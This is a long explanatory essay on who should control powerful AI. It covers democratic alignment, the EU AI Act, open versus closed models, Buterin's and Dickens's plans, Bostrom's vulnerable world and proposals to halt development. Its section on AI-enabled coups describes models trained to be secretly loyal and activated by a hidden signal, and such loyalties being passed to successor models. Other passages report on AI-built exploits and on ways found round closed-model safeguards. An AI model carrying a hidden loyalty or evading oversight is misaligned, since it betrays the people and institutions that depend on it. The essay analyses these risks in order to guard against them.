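Developers could ask experts in ethics to set an AI's rules, or let the people it affects decide. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for the democratic option. Certain knowledge of what is right would justify building it into an AI, but reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether questions of value have correct answers at all. Supporters of democratic alignment hope that a fair procedure can justify an AI's rules where moral theory can't.

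If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it, someone else's values restrict what you can do with it. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if this is coercion, the coercer is whoever set the rules, and the AI is the means, just as an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she does with her bank account. But whether it is coercion depends on the alternatives. If you can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher yourself, you are no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. If that assistant has become the standard way to shop, and buying meat without it is very difficult, its refusal takes away a real freedom.

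A democrat would still need to show that such coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid the problem by other means. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at each step. A vote that counts everyone equally already assumes a value that some people may reject, and it can't justify the rules it is held under. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on rules too weak to regulate AI effectively. Experts could make sure that several differently aligned AIs are available for every purpose, so nobody has to obey any one of them.

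Supporters of democracy could argue instead that large groups make better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this under certain conditions. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters are seldom independent. They would be even less independent if they all asked the same chatbot how to vote. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and the uncertainty about values puts that in doubt.

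Steingrüber and Baum conclude that combining expert judgement with public participation may work best, along with safeguards against monopoly and against AIs that all share the same values. This leaves a large role for competition, which would help the person who wants meat. Competition would do much less for the haulage owner's staff, because their employer picks the software, and nothing for the restaurants. The case for public rules is therefore strongest where people can't choose the AI that affects them.

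### Majorities can oppress people too

Public control can itself become oppressive. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. Most of their neighbours think it would teach a false religion that sends people to hell, so they will probably vote it down.

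Masley contrasts two ideas of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government, but no group can force its way of life on the others. A "homogenizing" democracy looks for the values of the good majority and makes everyone live by them. He considers the demand that AI models represent majority opinion to be homogenizing. He thinks it would be obviously wrong to ban a product because half of people hate it, when a quarter like it and the rest don't care, and he sees much of the campaign against data centres as an attempt to do this to people who use chatbots.

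He also warns progressives that they might not like the results of a vote on AI's values. In polling he cites, more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively. He says a model that matched the median American would be unsure about evolution and much more conservative than most people who call for democratic AI.

Masley supports public control over AI that could create dangerous new weapons or concentrate power in a few companies. His argument also doesn't justify letting developers choose their models' values. He is glad that today's models share some of his values, which he associates with city dwellers on the coasts, but a rural conservative could fairly ask why a technology company's employees should make that choice.

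Companies have found it hard to share this choice. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on an ethics board that Google set up with nine outside members. One was the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. Campaigners objected to her views on gender and sexuality, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week.

Constitutional rights are one answer to Masley's worry, because they let a majority govern but stop it from making some decisions. A legislature could forbid employers from secretly analysing their staff's politics, for example, but could not dictate what a chatbot says about God. Hamilton similarly criticises the writer Jamie Susskind's proposal that algorithms should follow their community's moral standards. He argues that those standards may violate some members' liberty. For republicans like Pettit,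 democracy is valuable because it protects people from domination, so a majority that dominates a minority defeats democracy's purpose.

But people who agree that everyone has rights may still disagree about what counts as harming someone else. The Catholics may believe that the mosque endangers souls. Those who want to stop your assistant from buying meat may believe that it harms animals. Masley points out that anyone who dislikes an activity can try to suppress it by claiming that it harms others. The economic argument for public control therefore depends on some agreement about which harms count, and economics alone can't provide it.

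Rights also need enforcement. Dean Ball, who now heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, wrote *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) in a personal capacity. It is about preserving individual rights and agency as AI advances, and it opens with James Madison's question of whether written guarantees, or "parchment barriers", could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison's answer was to divide power among institutions that could resist one another. In the United States, constitutional rights mostly restrain the government, so Mara would need ordinary legislation to protect her from her insurer.

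### What European law forbids

The European Union has legislation of this kind. Article 5 of its AI Act (2024) has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the threshold is high. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company intended to distort behaviour if the AI had that effect. A separate provision bans AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again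 only where significant harm is likely.

Mara would struggle to use this law. The photograph of her sister may well have influenced her without her noticing, but a walk in the rain isn't significant harm. Losing the choir might be, and the Act's preamble recognises that harm can build up over time. She would still have to show that the assistant caused her to stop going, and she can't remember deciding to stop.

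Article 5 also bans social scoring by companies and public bodies. They may not use AI to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. An insurer could breach this ban by charging Mara more because her messages suggested a bad temper. It would have a better defence if it charged her more for walking less, since exercise affects health.

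Enforcement began slowly, as several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming enforcement authorities. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover some of the state uses that Amodei fears most. From a republican point of view, the Act is also limited because Article 5 forbids some ways of using power over people but leaves the power itself in place, so Mara's insurer can still change the settings. Hamilton thinks two other EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, reduce domination by limiting the data that companies can accumulate and making them do more to police content.

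### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should stay in control of AI at all. Madison Mills wrote in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Proponents say it makes sense for people to drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Likewise, they say, once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

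Mills cited unnamed people on what Anthropic's employees think, and attributed the consensus only to "some employees". She had better evidence for what Amodei said. In a *New York Times* interview in February, he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

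Amodei answered the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He denied that people should "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, even if the claim were true. He said the same argument applies word for word to government by AI.

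This is close to Pettit's argument about the kind master, since an AI that governed well would still be a ruler nobody could remove. Some republicans are more hopeful about machines. Sparks and Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own and aren't swayed by hunger or pride. But they add that citizens must be able to challenge the algorithms' decisions and have equal influence over the officials in charge. Democracies already delegate decisions to judges and central banks, partly because they expect better decisions, and legislatures can change the laws that grant those powers. Amodei's argument is convincing against giving AI power that people can't take back, but much weaker against delegation that they can review and end.

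Amodei distinguishes governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, where he thinks automation is often desirable. Some cases fall between the two. Mills cites Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes one possible economy in which AI systems decide what makes sense to reward in humans and distribute resources accordingly. Even if the systems derived their criteria from human values, as Amodei suggests, they would be doing a large part of governing by deciding who gets what.

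People could also lose control one task at a time. Amodei says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he didn't say where the line should be. It adds that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock market filing. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Citizens might then still vote but be unable to judge what the systems were doing.

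Amodei's rivals had already spoken against handing society over to AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he also said that to prevent a handover, companies would have to deal with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

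Amodei accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since their companies all sell models that automate more and more work. But he also had commercial reasons to play down the difference. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that Anthropic had gone public the week before, and that its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he posted.

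All three men say that people should stay in charge, but that leaves open which people. Amodei wrote that no single party should make all the decisions about automation, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers should each make some of them. He didn't say who should divide up those decisions. Until legislatures do so, companies will settle much of the division themselves when they choose what to build and release.

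## The case for spreading powerful AI widely

Companies get to make these decisions because they own the capable models, and everyone else has to ask them for access. Some liberals would rather distribute the models widely. They argue that if Mara, her neighbours, her insurer and her government all had capable AI, none of them could impose their will on the others, and she wouldn't have to wait for a legislature to protect her.

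In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, the blogger Michael Dickens (2026) calls this "democratizing" artificial superintelligence (ASI). He means that many people should have their own AI. Like Masley, he opposes letting a majority decide what everyone's AI does. He points out that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could create such an advantage, and other people would then keep their liberties only as long as those who controlled it allowed, like the slave of Pettit's kind master.

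### An assistant of one's own

Suppose Mara downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a computer at home. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists the advantages in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). None of her data goes back to the company that made the model, she can adapt the model to her own purposes, and the company can't change or withdraw it. A republican would care most about the last advantage, because it means the company can't decide whether she may keep using the model.

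Mara's own assistant could then monitor the insurer's. After a month it might tell her that the photograph of her sister had appeared on eleven wet mornings and no dry ones, and that the choir had come last every Thursday. It doesn't need as much information about Mara as the insurer's software has, because it can find the pattern by counting. It could also fetch what she wants from a shop or a social network and leave out the countdown clock and the endless feed.

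Most people accept standard contracts because haggling over a clause would take more time than the clause is worth. An AI assistant could haggle with very little effort. The assistants that overbooked a city's restaurants could agree a deposit with each one. Mara's assistant could ask twenty insurers for cover without the step counting, and her threat to leave her current insurer would be more credible because she could switch in a minute. But if every insurer insists on managing its customers' behaviour, her assistant can only tell her that there is no alternative.

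She also can't read a model's parameters to find out what its makers trained it to favour. Owning a copy stops them from changing it later, but doesn't prove that they trained it to serve her interests.

### The Internet in reverse

Most people who use AI today do so on a company's terms. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, contrasts this with the early Internet, whose basic protocols carried anyone's data. People could publish, start a service or switch services without permission, because the processing happened on computers at the edges of the network. The leading AI systems do the processing centrally, on machines the developer controls. Users send requests and receive responses, and the more they rely on a system, the harder it is to leave.

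Konstantinos Komaitis concludes that the chance of AI helping democracy on balance is "effectively zero". He argues that platforms captured even the open Internet, so AI, as a closed technology, has no hope of resisting capture. He grants that open-source and locally run models can give users more control, but calls them exceptions. Supporters of spreading AI widely want to make these exceptions normal, and some of these models are already good enough that "effectively zero" seems too strong. But the history he cites should still worry supporters, because most people moved to a few convenient platforms even though the Internet's protocols stayed open.

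Training a leading AI model also costs far more than running a web server, which a student could do. Only well-funded organisations can train one, so everyone else depends on them to give their models away. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, records that Meta let people download Llama 2 in 2023 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface it controls.

### Keeping people necessary

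A person with a good AI assistant at home may still lose influence if nobody needs her work. This danger is called the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse of oil states, and *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes it. Those who coined the phrase propose averting AI catastrophes, spreading AI widely and making institutions more democratic.

Supporters of spreading AI widely want developers to build fewer agents that replace workers and more tools that make them more productive. A joiner, for example, may have spent twenty years learning which old houses have crooked walls and which customers change their minds. If she can train a model on her own records and keep it, people who want that knowledge have to pay her. If a large AI company collects the records first, buyers can pay the company instead. An AI that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year is a bargain for an employer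 who would otherwise pay a salary, but few workers could afford one to compete with him. Cheap open-weight models would help them.

The plan accepts that AI may eventually do most work better than people can. By then, its supporters hope, everyone will own AI agents that have detailed knowledge of their tastes and judgement and earn money for them. Because the state would tax people's income, it would still have a reason to care how they were doing. The law would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

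This last stage is the weakest. A personal computer made its owner more useful because somebody had to operate it, but an agent that earns money while its owner sleeps doesn't make the owner necessary. The state would need the agent, and could seize it or license it to someone else. Ownership is a legal right, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens has one less reason to protect their rights. So the plan also needs strong democratic institutions, and tools that keep people useful would at least give them time to build those institutions. In 2025 the plan's supporters thought there were at least a few years left, and more than a year has passed since then.

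### Buterin's two conditions

The plan's first part, averting catastrophes, draws on the work of Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum. According to Fortune (2023), he first set out his approach in an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that help defence more than attack and don't give more power to a central authority.

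In his view, neither condition is enough alone. If powerful technology spreads while attack is easier than defence, the likely result is a catastrophe or a protector who stays in charge permanently. If a central authority provides the defence, that authority may become the danger. He cites a scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads sound and video for software to interpret. He also rejects a general slowdown, because growth has done people enormous good and anyone who cheated would get ahead.

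Buterin imagines a new virus reaching a city in 2042. A software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. One resident, who has an immune condition, runs an open-source assistant on his own device. It recommends only the restaurants with the safest air. Thousands of people share their sensor readings, protected by cryptography that makes it hard to use the data for anything else. Air filters prevent much of the spread, and about 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected. The outbreak dies away within two months. Like Mara's assistant, the resident's steers him towards healthier evenings, but he controls it.

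Critics in AI safety told Buterin that there may be no time for any of this, because human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. He found this the most compelling objection. His first response was to propose legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that shuts it down unless three international bodies all sign an authorisation each week, so that the world's computing power could be cut by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

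The signatures would work for every machine or none, a clever safeguard that would stop anyone from shutting down a rival's data centres while keeping their own running. But any one of the three bodies could still threaten to withhold its signature until it got something it wanted, so a plan meant to avoid central authority would give each of them a veto over most of the world's AI.

### Dickens's gradual plan

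Defensive technology also doesn't make the first builder of superintelligence share it. Dickens has a plan for this, which he describes as "not a great plan" but less bad than many others:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better model, making sure that it couldn't defeat all the existing assistants combined.
3. Give everyone the new model, then go back to the second step.

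The developer's best choice is to share the new model. If it kept the model to itself, it would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose because the improvement was small.

To illustrate the condition, suppose 1,000 people each have one assistant with a strength of 1, and that strengths add up. The table shows whether a developer that kept its new model to itself could beat them.

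| Situation | Developer's copies | Strength of each | Developer's total | Opponents' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvement | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Big leap | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Small improvement, far more computers | 2,000 | 1.2 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Small improvement, only one person in ten resists | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 100 |

The plan works only in the first situation. A small improvement isn't enough if the developer can run many more copies than everyone else, or if most people would rather not fight. Combining the strengths of many weaker parties may not be enough to match a stronger one either. A thousand weak chess players voting on every move will probably still lose to a grandmaster.

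Small steps also take a long time. If each model is 20% stronger than the last, it takes 38 rounds to produce one 1,000 times stronger than the first, or nine and a half years at one round every three months. If the developer had a 2% chance of getting away with cheating in each round, the chance of completing all 38 rounds safely would be about 46%.

Dickens himself gives the gradual approach "maybe a 1–10% chance of working". His estimate covers only the problem of a builder who refuses to share. He doubts the approach would help if attack is easier than defence, since someone could still use a personal superintelligence to do catastrophic damage. It would also need a binding treaty, monitoring of AI chips and some way to shut down a rogue developer's data centres, so he thinks it would be no easier than the pause he prefers.

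He adds two problems that would remain even if everyone got an assistant. Many superintelligent agents with different goals could fight, or threaten each other and carry out the threats. Factory-farmed chickens will never have assistants to argue for them, so a balance of power among people would do nothing for animals.

### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models are the closest thing today to Dickens's third step. Epoch AI compared them with closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open-weight model was, on average, four months behind the leading model. The test was generous, because it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an older leader in just 5% of repeated calculations on resampled test results. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. The best open-weight model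 scored an average of 8 points below the leading model at the time on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured AI models' skill at cyberattacks using 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months before it. On the networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. One network required a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, although nobody was actively defending any of the networks. For most of 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. Epoch used a different measure, so the two figures don't show that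 the gap has widened again.

A company that refuses to sell some capability can therefore expect other people to have something similar within months. The gap in capability can still be large, though, and if AI progress speeds up, it will grow even if the time lag stays the same. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

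Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. Dickens's plan depends on how strong a model the developer could keep for itself, which a comparison of released models can't measure.

### Governments can download models too

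A short lag between closed and open-weight models helps Mara, but it also helps any government that wants to watch her. Patel expects that by 2028 at the latest, open-weight models will be able to do any surveillance that the best closed models of early 2027 could do. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to help, the government could use an open-weight model instead. Watching cameras doesn't require the best model, so a lag of a few months would hardly slow the government down.

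Patel would like to believe that citizens could use AI to check their government as effectively as the government uses it to monitor them, but he doubts it. AI amplifies the power people already have, and the government starts with the police and the army. He admits he has no answer to this problem.

Supporters of open models can reply that closing them wouldn't stop a determined state, which could train its own model or pressure a company that refused to help. Open models also benefit citizens. A local newspaper with two reporters could use AI to compare every amendment to a bill with the records of who had lobbied for it, which would once have taken a large staff. But publishing the results helps only if voters or courts act on them, while a police force can act on its own surveillance the same day. Open weights don't create this imbalance, but they weaken one of the few checks on it, a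 company's refusal to help.

Having the same model as the government doesn't give Mara the same computing power either. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. At that price, someone with $1,190 could pay for 1,000 attempts, and an agency with $119 million could pay for 100 million. If computing became cheaper, both could buy more attempts, but the agency could still buy 100,000 times as many. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year or less, so an assistant that runs entirely in Mara's home may be a year behind the best AI.

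That is good enough for some kinds of defence. An old model can notice that a photograph appears only on wet mornings, and a well-encrypted message is as hard for a rich government to break as for a poor one. As Buterin argues, spreading AI widely protects people best where defending is much easier than attacking, which may not be true of computer security.

### Attack and defence

Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the AI model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes of this kind for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Skilled attackers could already do this, but now someone with much less skill can do it by paying to run an AI model.

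The makers of open-weight models can't do much to prevent such uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Researchers at Far.ai did find hundreds of ways round the safeguards of two closed models. But the developers of closed models can repair a safeguard or ban a user, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

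Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help stop a break-in by AI agents from OpenAI, a closed company. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face also has many engineers who know how to use these models, so its success is weak evidence that hospitals could do the same.

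A more radical reply is that ordinary people need the power to attack. Bronze weapons required scarce metal, so a small elite could rule everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of people. Armoured knights gave the advantage back to the few, until firearms made a peasant dangerous to a knight. On this view, people won rights when rulers had reason to fear them, and defensive technology protects rulers at least as well as it protects anyone else. But modern democracies also developed while states needed educated workers, so it is hard to say how much guns contributed. AI weapons will probably favour whoever can afford the most of them. And if everyone gained the power to do great harm, the public would soon want a protector, as Buterin fears.

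He would rather strengthen defences before dangerous capabilities spread. AISI similarly sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough for a browser company, which can send out an update overnight. A hospital that has to test every update against its scanners and drug pumps will need to start earlier, and someone will have to decide whether to give it the best model before everyone else.

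## The case for keeping powerful AI in few hands, or not building it

While only a few organisations hold the best model, they can choose whom to serve, so a hospital can get it before criminals have anything like it. That head start ends once anyone can download the model. People who fear wide diffusion for this reason disagree about how few organisations should hold such models. Some would accept several companies under government supervision, some want a single project, and others think nobody should build superintelligence yet.

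### A few companies under supervision

A trained model may cost billions of dollars to develop, but it is a file, and a thief who copies it once has the whole model and can give copies to anyone. Suppose each organisation that holds such a model has a 3% chance of having it stolen in a given year. With three holders, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 9%. With thirty, it is about 60%, and probably higher, because smaller firms tend to have weaker security.

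Three companies are also easier to inspect than thirty. A regulator could station specialists in each one, who would learn how it trains its systems and could ask about an odd test result the same day. Having three companies also preserves some competition, since a customer who dislikes one can try another, and each has a motive to expose its rivals' failings.

The United States has taken a small step in this direction. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily, and that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. The government has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. ARI's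 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump in September, asked him to publish the framework and pointed out that the government gets priority access.

Officials' early access to models is the plan's weakest point. An official who has a model a month before the public could use the time to fix hospitals' software or to break into the opposition's computers. If the rules are secret, voters can't tell which of these uses are allowed.

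### One project, and Bostrom's urn

Supervised companies would still race one another. Each may believe that another month of testing would let a rival that tests less take the lead, so all of them test less than they would like. A single project could test for longer because it would have no rival to overtake it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. But the commission wanted to beat China, so its project would have replaced a race between companies with a race between governments. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international version, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

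The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument for giving central authorities this much power, though he writes about technology in general. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, he and van der Merwe compare invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn contains one, people will probably draw it eventually, and they can't put it back because nobody knows how to un-invent something.

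Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, the police can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and no authority can reliably stop states. People also have very different motives, and a few would like to destroy everything.

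Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only some glass, some metal and an electric current. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 bombers. If the police stopped 99% of them, the other 80 could still destroy 80 cities. Punishment doesn't deter someone who expects to die, so the police would have to catch each bomber beforehand. They couldn't know in advance who would build a bomb, so they would have to watch everyone. A single country that refused to do this would endanger all the others, so Bostrom thinks global governance would be necessary as well as surveillance.

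The "freedom tag" that Buterin cites as a danger comes from this paper. Bostrom argues that the possibility that the world is vulnerable gives people a reason to want surveillance and global governance, and that the more likely this possibility is, the stronger the reason. People would have to weigh that reason against what a despot could do with the same tools. Bostrom doesn't claim that the world is vulnerable, or that governments should start issuing tags.

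The argument only partly applies to AI. A free model that could guide anybody through making a pandemic virus would be close to a black ball. But training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. At least for now, inspectors trying to find out who is training such a system can look for these buildings instead of searching Mara's kitchen.

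### Not building it yet

Dickens would rather halt AI development than follow his own plan for spreading AI step by step. Even if engineers can make superintelligence do exactly what its owners want, he argues, terrorists could still use it, and plotters could use it to seize power or make a dictatorship permanent. He therefore wants the major countries to sign a treaty not to build dangerous AI.

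Governments can end a halt on building superintelligence whenever they like. Every other plan gives superintelligence to somebody, whether a few executives, a government or the whole public, and may be impossible to reverse if it turns out badly.

A halt could also lead to deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if superintelligence would have halved that number, each year of delay would mean five million more deaths. But if the halt lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, as many as would be lost in sixteen years of delay. By this calculation, a halt is worthwhile even if the reduction in risk is quite small. The calculation doesn't support a halt that careful developers obey while careless ones carry on in secret, because such a halt might not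 lower the risk at all.

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Its members would track AI chips and check how they were used. They would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could still use existing AI.

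A halt could prevent a permanent AI tyranny, but would leave most of today's behavioural management in place. Mara might be disappointed by how little it changed for her, since her insurer's assistant and Patel's camera scheme could both run on AI that already exists.

### How much monitoring would a halt need?

A halt would need monitoring too, but at first mostly of companies. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory, record where they went and visit the data centres. Inspectors would need to know how many chips ran together and for how long, but not what people asked their AI assistants.

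Inspection gets harder as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number to a third every year. After five years it would take about 400 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office. After nine years it would take about five, which would fit under a desk, so inspectors would need access to people's homes.

The draft agreement restricts research to prevent this. If nobody finds better methods, the inspectors can check only large buildings. But they would have to watch researchers, perhaps by reading their papers before publication and questioning them about their work. That would affect thousands of specialists instead of billions of people, but it would still censor a science, and Mill would have objected. Some researchers would carry on privately, and the police might want to read their messages to find them.

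How much a halt restricts freedom therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. Governments could probably enforce a five-year halt without most people noticing. Over thirty years, they might have to choose between permanently policing a branch of computer science and something closer to Bostrom's tags. Supporters can argue that five years might be enough to find a safe way to build superintelligence, or to improve the institutions that would control it. But they would need to say in advance what would end the halt, because inspectors have their own reasons for wanting it to continue.

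### How a few people could seize power

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, studies how societies might cope with very rapid progress in AI. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that keeping advanced AI in few hands could itself lead to disaster. Like Amodei, it starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. It describes three ways round this need.

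A leader could gradually replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that take instructions from his office. Each purchase might look like a sensible saving, but eventually nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues want AI in government to put the law above any official's orders and to refuse to help with a coup. They also want to prevent any one person from commanding too much of the military's AI.

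Someone who helps to train a model could also make it secretly loyal to him. An army might use the model for years without trouble until he gave it a signal. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find this. If the signal were a random string of eight letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and auditors who tried a million a day would need 572 years to try them all. So the auditors would also have to inspect how the developer trained the model, and security would have to stop even senior staff from tampering with it. The danger increases if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to them.

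The remaining danger is exclusive access. A few people at the leading developer might have thousands of copies of a model that could plan strategy and break into computers, while nobody else had anything comparable. Disabling the phone network and the broadcasters on the night of a disputed election might be enough for them to take power without defeating an army, and the fewer accomplices that takes, the more people could try it. Davidson and colleagues would give several independent bodies, such as other branches of government, access to the same capabilities, and would restrict what the developer's own staff can ask a model to do.

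Sharing access to a model can make theft harder to prevent, because each extra organisation that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. This is less of a problem if the independent bodies use the model remotely, as customers of a cloud service do. Ten of them could then monitor one another while the model file stayed in one or two buildings. But whoever controlled the buildings could cut them off, perhaps when they most needed access.

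Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on how earlier coups worked and on forecasts of what AI will do. It is strongest against a single national project, whose leader would have the most capable AI and might also command the army. If three companies had powerful AI instead, a plotter inside one would face two rivals whose models might be good enough to expose or resist him.

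### Caplan on world government

An international project would be harder for any one leader to capture, but it would bring a different danger. The economist Bryan Caplan describes it in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In a post about the argument (Econlib, 2005), he explains that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it finds successors who will keep it going. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and some of those leaders will lose faith in the system when they see how their neighbours live.

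A world government would have no neighbours, so its future leaders would never see a country doing better, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is any movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. AI might solve it, because a dying ruler could leave behind a system trained to apply his doctrine exactly as he did. Such a system would never begin to doubt the doctrine after seeing that people lived better abroad.

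Outside pressure doesn't always work. North Korea's ruling family has kept power for three generations by shutting out most foreign influence, even though the country has fallen far behind South Korea.

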